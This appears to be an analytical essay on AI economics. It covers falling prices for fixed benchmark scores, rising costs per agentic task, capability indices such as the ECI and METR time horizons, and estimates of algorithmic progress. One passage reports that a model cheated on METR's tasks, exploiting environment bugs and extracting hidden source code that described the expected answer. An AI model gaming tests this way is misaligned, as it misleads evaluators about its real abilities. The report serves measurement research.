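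The estimate also depends on smaller choices, such as the start and end months. Half of the decline in Zhu's index happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the rate from 1.7x to 1.5x. The first version of the paper ended in August 2026 instead of July and gave 2.1x. Zhu dropped August after finding that its data came from a different source and that most of the apparent fall was due to the switch.

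The capability scale can change the estimated rate of price decline even if the ranking of models stays the same. Zhu flagged possible contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale. Removing them left the ranking almost identical (a correlation of 0.998), but under one statistical treatment it cut the estimated fall in price from 2.4x to 1.5x a year. A hedonic index depends on how far apart models are on the scale. If a new model sells at its predecessor's price, the improvement amounts to a price cut, and the better the new model is, the larger the cut.

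### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

The price of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and tasks now use far more tokens. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever* puts a basic chatbot answer at 50 to 500 tokens and a multi-step job for an AI agent at 100,000 to over a million. At the 2022 price of $20 per million tokens, a 500-token answer cost one cent. At the 2024 price of $0.07, a million-token job costs seven cents. A user who moved from the first to the second would pay seven times as much per request, even though the price per token had fallen by a factor of 286.

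Agents use so many tokens because they repeatedly feed their accumulated context back into the model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares agentic coding with coding chat and code reasoning, and finds that input tokens drive the cost of agentic coding for this reason. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, ten steps need 55,000 input tokens and a hundred steps need about 5 million, over ninety times as many. Developers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step, but agentic tasks remain much more expensive even with this discount.

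A low price per token can also be a bad guide to the price of a task. Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget* reports that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere ran models on more than 6,800 tasks, and that the model with the lower token price cost more in 32 per cent of cases. In one example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished a task in 85 steps for $1. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a lower token price, took nearly a thousand steps, cost $14 and failed. A buyer who needs one correct result also has to pay for the failed attempts.

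It is less certain that the price of a completed task has fallen at all. Zhu built three series for it. One rises 0.31 a year in logarithms from April 2025, another rises 0.79 from September 2025, and the third falls 0.48 from March 2026. The series use different methods and cover different periods, and all of their confidence intervals include zero. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. These series are also not enough to refute the 13x fall per question that Roodman reports, since they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. But a benchmark question has a known answer and takes one sitting, so a fall in its price may not carry over to open-ended work.

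The same multiplication explains why the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the record costs ten times more. Higher spending also accounts for some of the improvement in scores. On GPQA Diamond, Pareto models improved only about half as fast at a constant cost per run, though the difference was much smaller for maths.

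Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of benchmarks, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges for stored text by 75 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). AI can cost more per task without becoming a worse bargain, because harder tasks often need more steps, as Epoch AI notes, and would also take a person longer. Redwood Research estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can complete half the time, they cost roughly 3 per cent as much as a human, and that this share has not risen.

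### Hardware, margins and algorithms

A developer can lower its price because chips have improved, because the model needs less computation, or because competition has squeezed its profit margin. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can host such a model, so it should sell for close to what it costs to run. The authors treat a faster fall among closed models as the effect of competition. They then divide the open-weight trend by the improvement in chips and attribute the rest to algorithms. Applied to their estimates for all Pareto models, the same division gives these factors:

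| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 3.2x |
| Competition maths | 11.7x | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.3x |

The paper's figure of about 3x comes from two estimates for algorithms that agree closely. The data are too imprecise to support such close agreement, since the 90 per cent intervals are 1.5x to 6.8x for science and 1.4x to 7.9x for maths. The competition effect could easily be chance. The hardware factor matters less. The paper assumes that the cost of computing falls 30 per cent a year, which is a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 (a 30 per cent improvement in performance per dollar) or 1.49 (the recent rate for chips) instead moves the remainder only between 3.1x and 3.6x.

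The choice of models matters far more. When all open-weight models are included, not only the Pareto ones, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2x a year. That is less than the assumed gain from hardware, so the remainder attributed to algorithms is 0.85x, which would implausibly mean that algorithms got worse. The remainder also reflects developers' efforts to optimise for speed and for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

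Even a reliable 3x would measure the efficiency of running models, not of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, argues that most of the 3x comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. As the large models improve, some of the improvement carries over to the small ones, which then reach scores that used to require a bigger model. If this is right, the fall in prices depends on continued spending at the frontier, and a growth model that treated the two as separate sources of progress would count some of it twice.

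Measuring physical capacity instead of price avoids the problem of margins. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. Each unit of chip speed therefore supported about 1.8x as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this gain may still come from hardware, because a count of 8-bit operations leaves out improvements in memory. If the estimate holds the workload fixed, it suggests that the cost of serving a given model falls about 2.6x a year, which is the 1.8x gain multiplied by the 1.49x gain in chip speed per dollar. The larger falls in the price of a benchmark score would then have to come partly from smaller models that reach the same score, or from thinner margins.

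Margins could even be negative. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, objected that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. Such a subsidy would matter more to a modeller inferring technical progress from prices than to one measuring what businesses pay for AI. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

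### Choosing the level after the fall

Examples chosen after the prices are known can show much larger falls than the average. Roodman and Bye begin with a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach for $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall by their estimate. At their average rate of a 13-fold fall a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

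The threshold method has a similar bias even when nobody picks the example. A line needs at least two prices, so the average leaves out scores that only one expensive model has reached, where the price has yet to fall. The first price in each series also tends to be high because the first model to reach a score is often a large one at the frontier. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

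They find that the cost of a capability level falls 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75x and 4.7x a year. If the rate slows evenly in between, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Two researchers studying the same market could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of four just because one chose newer levels. This might partly explain the jump from 50x to 200x in Epoch AI's 2025 study, because levels have less time to age in data that start in January 2024.

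A study can reduce the bias by choosing its capability levels before looking at prices, listing those that have only one price so far, and reporting the rate by age. Registering the method beforehand also helps, but doesn't settle every choice in advance. Zhu registered a method and still had to decide what to do about August 2026 after seeing the data.

### The direction and the rate

The lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2026, and this decline qualifies as a stylised fact. It holds whether the price is measured per token or per question, and for science, maths and games. The studies are not fully independent, because Gundlach and colleagues and Zhu both take prices from the website Artificial Analysis and scores from Epoch AI. It would be premature to extend the finding to the price of completing tasks in ordinary work. The rate of decline is not a stylised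 fact, because it varies with the period, benchmark, score level and set of models.

A falling price is a weak test of a growth model, because cheaper chips alone would cause it. Evidence that prices fall faster than chips improve would be more informative. Most of the estimates imply that they do, but the low end of Zhu's range across methods, 1.4x a year, does not.

A more demanding candidate for a stylised fact is that prices fall fastest at high and newly reached levels of capability. Gundlach and colleagues find that prices fall 31-fold a year for the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In Epoch AI's data, the fall slows as a capability level ages. Zhu also finds a faster fall at the higher threshold, though that estimate is very uncertain. Some of the pattern may come from how the levels were selected, so it should be tested on levels fixed in advance.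 If the pattern holds in that test, it would rule out any model in which a single efficiency term lowers the price of every capability at the same rate.

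## Measuring the rise in capability

A growth model also needs a data series for its output, which in this case is the capability of AI models. No single benchmark can provide that series for long, because AI models score close to zero on a hard new test and then improve quickly until there are no questions left to get right, sometimes within months. Researchers have built longer series by estimating ability from many overlapping benchmarks, by timing people on the tasks they give to models, and by adding up all the records in a large public database.

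### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

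score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, they would score 23 and 88 per cent. On an easier benchmark with difficulty 1 and the same slope, they would score 86 and 99 per cent. The easier benchmark makes GPT-5 look only slightly better, although the gap in capability is the same.

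The estimation has three steps:

1. Collect scores. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the possible pairs. Models with three or fewer scores drop out.
2. Adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones (by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values).
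3. Fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The third step is necessary because the data can't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty doubles while every slope halves, or if the same constant is added to every capability and difficulty. The zero and the size of a unit are therefore conventions. The public ECI uses different conventions, under which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.

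The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores and the equation. It assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This assumption works fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Ho and colleagues find that some Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified's programming tasks and worse on a test that involves images. Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern.

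### Timing people on the same tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. These times therefore describe only people who could do the work, and just 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

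Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and β are estimated for the model. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The equation has the same form as the one for the ECI, except that human time replaces an estimated difficulty.

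A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues find that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. Such a model would succeed 88% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 12% on tasks ten times as long (own arithmetic). The horizon also differs from the time a model spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

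The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this trend more than the estimated horizon of any one model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the estimates together.

But the slope also depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set to 228 tasks. With the new set, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the two sets share most of their tasks.

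### Chaining records together

The index of Douglas and Verstyuk covers a much wider range of AI, including Atari games, translation and medical images. It uses Papers With Code, a public database that listed results for 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset when they retrieved it in November 2024. They calculate the index as follows:

1. For each combination, keep the best result so far.
2. When a new result beats it, calculate the proportional improvement. A rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent counts as 5 per cent.
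3. Average the day's improvements, giving more weight to combinations with more results.
4. Multiply by the number of records that day, divided by the number of combinations added during the past year.
5. Add 1 to get the day's growth factor, multiply the factors for all days together, and take the logarithm.

Suppose researchers set two records on one day. One is a 5 per cent improvement on a task with 30 results and the other a 20 per cent improvement on a task with 10. The average improvement, weighted by number of results, is 8.75 per cent. If researchers added 100 combinations in the past year, the day's growth is 8.75 × 2 ÷ 100, or 0.175 per cent.

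Some of these choices have large effects. If accuracy rises from 98 to 99 per cent, the formula gives an improvement of 1 per cent. If the database lists the same result as an error rate, which falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the formula gives 50 per cent. The index also depends on how quickly people publish new benchmarks, because of the division in step 4. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 combinations have ten or more results.

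### The slopes and their dates

| Series | Period | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI frontier, paper's scale | To late 2025 | 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67) |
| ECI frontier, public scale | September 2024 to November 2026 | 14 points a year |
| 50% time horizon, original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | Doubles every 207 days (166–240) |
| 50% time horizon, version 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | Doubles every 197 days |
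| The same | 2023 to 2025 | Doubles every 131 days (107–161) |
| The same | 2024 to 2025 | Doubles every 89 days |
| Douglas and Verstyuk's index | 2009 to 2024 | Doubles every 2.5 to 3 years |

The doubling times of 197 and 89 days correspond to growth of 3.6x and 17x a year. Version 1.1 has no estimates for models from before 2023, so the 197-day figure relies on estimates from the original tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these doubling times. The 14 points come from Epoch AI, which estimates 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

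METR's most recent estimate of how fast capability is rising covers only Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It comes from a review, published on 5 November 2026, of the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Readers can't check much of METR's review, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

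Epoch AI's public index, by contrast, has followed one straight line since September 2024. The two indices may test different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's has more agentic and coding tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. Naam offers another explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company can do that while the frontier moves at its usual pace.

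### How a change of units changes the shape

The ECI rises in a straight line, while the time horizon grows exponentially. These descriptions sound like different theories of progress, but they are compatible. Ho and colleagues find that a simple formula converts one scale into the other:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table starts with GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and adds 0.55 units a year. The last column shows scores on an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.15 and slope 3.

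| Year | Capability | 50% time horizon | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 16% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 84% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 96% |

Capability grows steadily, the horizon grows 7.6x a year, and the benchmark score slows down in the third year. All three columns describe the same models. (A factor of 7.6 a year means doubling about every four months. The paper's main text says about five, but its footnote calculates four.)

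"Constant growth" can therefore be an artefact of the scale. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this shows only the shape of the trend in hours. If capability is proportional to hours, the third year in the table brought more progress than all the years before it, since the horizon rose by 24 hours from a base of less than four. Using the logarithm of hours avoids this conclusion, but it treats going from two seconds to four as the same amount of progress as going from one week to two.

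The ECI's straight line also depends on the choice of scale. The logistic curve in the equation determines how large a gain in capability each gain in score represents. If the shape of the curve could differ between benchmarks, the same scores would fit a scale with different spacing.

Douglas and Verstyuk publish their index as the logarithm of a running product, and treat it as a logarithm when they compare growth rates. The doubling every 2.5 to 3 years therefore describes the product, while the index itself rises roughly linearly.

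This can distort a growth model because an elasticity compares percentage changes. A year's gain is 0.55 units on the paper's scale, or 21 per cent of GPT-5's score, and 14 points on the public ECI, or 9 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's score. If training compute grows 5x a year and the modeller ignores better algorithms, the implied elasticity of capability with respect to compute is 0.12 on the paper's scale, 0.05 on the public ECI and 1.26 for the time horizon (own arithmetic from logarithmic growth rates). The first two elasticities differ mainly because Epoch AI moved the scale's zero point.

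Some results don't depend on the units used to measure capability. A one-hour horizon in the example corresponds to a capability of 2.35 and a benchmark score of 65 per cent, and the models pass this threshold after 1.4 years on every scale. If training compute grows 5x a year, they pass it with nine times the compute of year 0. This is why it helps to define algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed for a given capability. The definition requires only that people can tell when two models have the same capability.

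A change of units also preserves the ranking of models and the lead, in months, of one model over another. Ho and colleagues find the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months at 0.55 units a year. A smooth change of units also preserves a sudden change in speed. If capability starts to rise twice as fast on a particular day, the horizon in minutes also starts to rise twice as fast on that day. But a smooth change of units can create or remove a gradual acceleration.

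### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails at many tasks. If it solves nearly all of the longest ones, METR can't tell at what task length its success rate falls to half, because many values of *h* fit the data almost equally well. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed timed attempts at only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

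The effect was visible by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). This was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the interval is so wide that the jump could be noise. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The last model in its public update log is Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May.

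A month later, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on what the evaluator does with such runs:

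| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Even at one doubling every 89 days, that is more than a year of progress, so a modeller could get almost any recent slope by choosing how to score the cheating.

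The 80% horizon can be used to measure progress for somewhat longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the tasks look exhausted only because METR asks for 50% success. If 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, they should reach the 16-hour limit 2.3 doublings later, or about seven months at the 2024–2025 rate. However, the two series may not be interchangeable. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay about the faster trend, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed like a leap at 50% success but is close to a straight line through earlier models at 80%.

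Other sets of tasks have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses separate tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came so close to solving them all that its estimated time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. The ECI can add new benchmarks, but their difficulty is hard to estimate while every model scores near zero. The ECI is also imprecise for the highest-scoring models. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4 points, a gap equal to about half a year of progress at 14 points a year.

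METR has also tried a scale without a maximum score. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The first trial tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Economists can use dollar figures directly, but one task and six models are too little data for a time series yet.

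### Do the scales measure anything?

Critics object that these scales measure nothing well defined, even below the ceiling. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR's own data support part of this. When Kwa and colleagues gave people real problems from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task therefore has no single human length, and a model's horizon depends on whether the people timed were newcomers or experts.

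Internal data from AI companies suggest that the gap is large in ordinary work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He gets 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend with ECI scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A constant gap like this would not affect the growth rate, because dividing every horizon by 33 leaves the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier problems among their own tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's more damaging point is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved.

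Defenders of the scales can reply that separate measurements agree, which would be surprising if each scale reflected only the quirks of its own tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to about 60 per cent of the models that had both scores and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI also finds that both series sped up in 2024.

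Almost any two series that rise over time are correlated, so a harder test of whether two capability scales agree is whether a model above the trend on one is also above it on the other. The scales agree poorly on Mythos, which seemed to break METR's chart but, Marcus notes, was not far off trend on the ECI. Rates can also differ between sets of tasks in the same field. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

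The series also share limitations. They test many of the same models, and benchmark designers tend to write problems that distinguish between current models. Both also rely heavily on programming and other tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

The agreement still helps decide which models are better and roughly when they passed a given level. Frontier models have passed successively higher thresholds on checkable tasks since 2019, and a growth model should reproduce this. A constant growth rate of capability is not a stylised fact in the same sense, because no measurement has yet shown which scale the rate should be constant on.

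## Estimating algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it as a residual, from the gains in capability that growing compute doesn't explain. If they miss half the compute behind a new model, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Central estimates of efficiency gains run from about 2x to about 60x a year, and many of the intervals around them are wider than that range.

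### Two ways to infer the residual

The simpler method fits a line to the least training compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score, just as the price estimates fit one to the lowest price. It needs no theory of how compute produces capability. But many developers keep their training compute secret, so each line is fitted to few models, and one unusual pair can produce an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that this pair alone implies a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 240 million-fold.

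The other method fits one equation to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They added a time trend to each term:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−r(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s(Y − Y₀))

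Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the date in years and Y₀ a reference date. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as N and D grow, and r and s determine how quickly it falls over time with N and D fixed.

The next step is to express progress over time as an equivalent increase in parameters and data. A year of progress shrinks the first term as much as multiplying N by e^(r/α) would, so "effective parameters" double every (α/r) × ln 2 years. Similarly, effective data double every (β/s) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. As a hypothetical example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

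"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on three standard text datasets. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data widened the annual range to between 1.5x and 64x.

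The equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so every developer has the same algorithms at any moment and a new algorithm saves the same factor of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues knew that the second assumption might be wrong, and three of the roughly 90 versions of the equation they tried had different or changing exponents. Their preferred version explained about 91 per cent of the variation in held-out data and the alternatives explained 88 to 91 per cent, so it was hard to determine from the historical data whether the savings varied with the size of the run.

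### The value of extra compute

In 2025 Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with the capability scores behind the ECI, for models from 2023 onwards. Their equation is shorter:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures the gain in capability from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To keep differences in algorithms from affecting the estimate, k was estimated within families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

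A rough calculation shows that the result depends heavily on k. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, so effective compute must have grown by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year. If training compute grew 5x a year, dividing that factor by five gives the yearly growth due to algorithmic progress.

| k | Models used to estimate k | Implied growth of effective compute | Left for algorithms |
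| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | LLaMA 3.1 | 98x | 20x |
| 0.168 | Average of the three families | 26x | 5.3x |
| 0.20 | LLaMA 2 | 16x | 3.1x |
| 0.22 | All models with compute estimates | 12x | 2.4x |

The last column is close to the paper's own estimates of 20x, 6x, 4x and 2.7x for the same values of k. The largest k is less than twice the smallest, yet the estimated rate of algorithmic progress changes eightfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their estimates across the three families range from 1x to 50x.

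A modeller therefore has to take k and the rate of progress from the same study. Progress of 20x a year combined with a k of 0.20 and 5x growth in compute would raise capability by 0.92 units a year, far more than the measured 0.55.

### The estimates side by side

The same paper reports two cross-checks. The first tracked the least compute used to reach each of ten fixed capability levels, which fell by a median of about 10x a year. The second, a plain regression of capability on compute and date, gave 20x a year, but compute and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression.

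Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who was first author on both papers, collected the published estimates in February 2026. They include a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who tracked the least compute needed to reach fixed scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year, or by almost 60x in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented score levels. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated 3x a year using a statistical model. Ho's best guess, after allowing for all of these estimates and for training after the initial run, is 10x a year.

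| Estimate | Data | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Capability scores since 2023 | 6x | 1x–50x |
| The same, fixed capability | Capability scores since 2023 | 10x (median) | 2x–400x |
| The same, regression | Capability scores since 2023 | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
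| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly initial training | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Index scores, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%, around his guess of 20x) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

The intervals overlap so much that the estimates don't contradict each other. They also don't measure quite the same thing.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in what a leading developer can achieve with the compute it has. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable, may have learned how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's output. This last method, called distillation, lets followers reach the frontier with less compute but does much less to advance it. Epoch AI notes that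 DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with only 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT, and the two runs together used 103 per cent of the original compute.

A growth model of frontier capability needs the frontier rate, while a model of how AI spreads needs the catch-up rate. The frontier rate is harder to observe because measuring it requires knowing what an old method would have achieved with today's compute, and nobody pays for a very large training run with outdated methods.

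Inefficient models can also steepen the slope. If a developer sets a record by spending heavily, the next model to match it seems to show a sudden advance. Scher's estimate for one level is 30,000x a year. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which a critic of the analysis regarded as inefficient, lowers the weighted average to 44x but doesn't change the median. A few inefficient models therefore don't explain most of the gap between 16x and 3x. Missing data could explain more of it, because a line can't start from an efficient closed model that has no compute estimate.

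The estimates also differ in how they treat post-training, the training that follows a model's initial pass through a large body of text. The 2024 estimate excludes it, while the later ones include some of its benefits. Epoch AI put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on science and maths benchmarks. A single gain of that size multiplies the estimated annual rate by 3.2 if the estimate covers two years, but by only 1.26 if it covers ten. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has been shifted to inference.

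Whitfill has challenged the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the assumption attributes their whole advantage to compute, which makes the estimate of k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If those companies are less efficient than others, the errors are reversed. The 2025 results illustrate the first case, since estimating k from all developers together instead of within families reduced the main result from 6x to 2.7x. Anson Ho concedes that the objection could be devastating to his 2024 paper, because correcting for it might make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

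Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year, up from 1.68x in a paper his team published in 2020. He has seen data that outsiders haven't, but his estimate may include gains that should be counted as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60 to 40 per cent because of communication between chips, and restores it to 60 per cent with clever programming. An engineer might call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but it is already included in the growth in compute, so multiplying the two figures would count it twice.

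### Looking for the missing inventions

DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with how similar their algorithms look. Even the 2024 estimate of 2.8x a year implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind that 22,000x. They built a small Transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models now use, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

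The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67x. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function (the formula applied to each unit's output) gave 1.17x. The schedule for slowing learning during training made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

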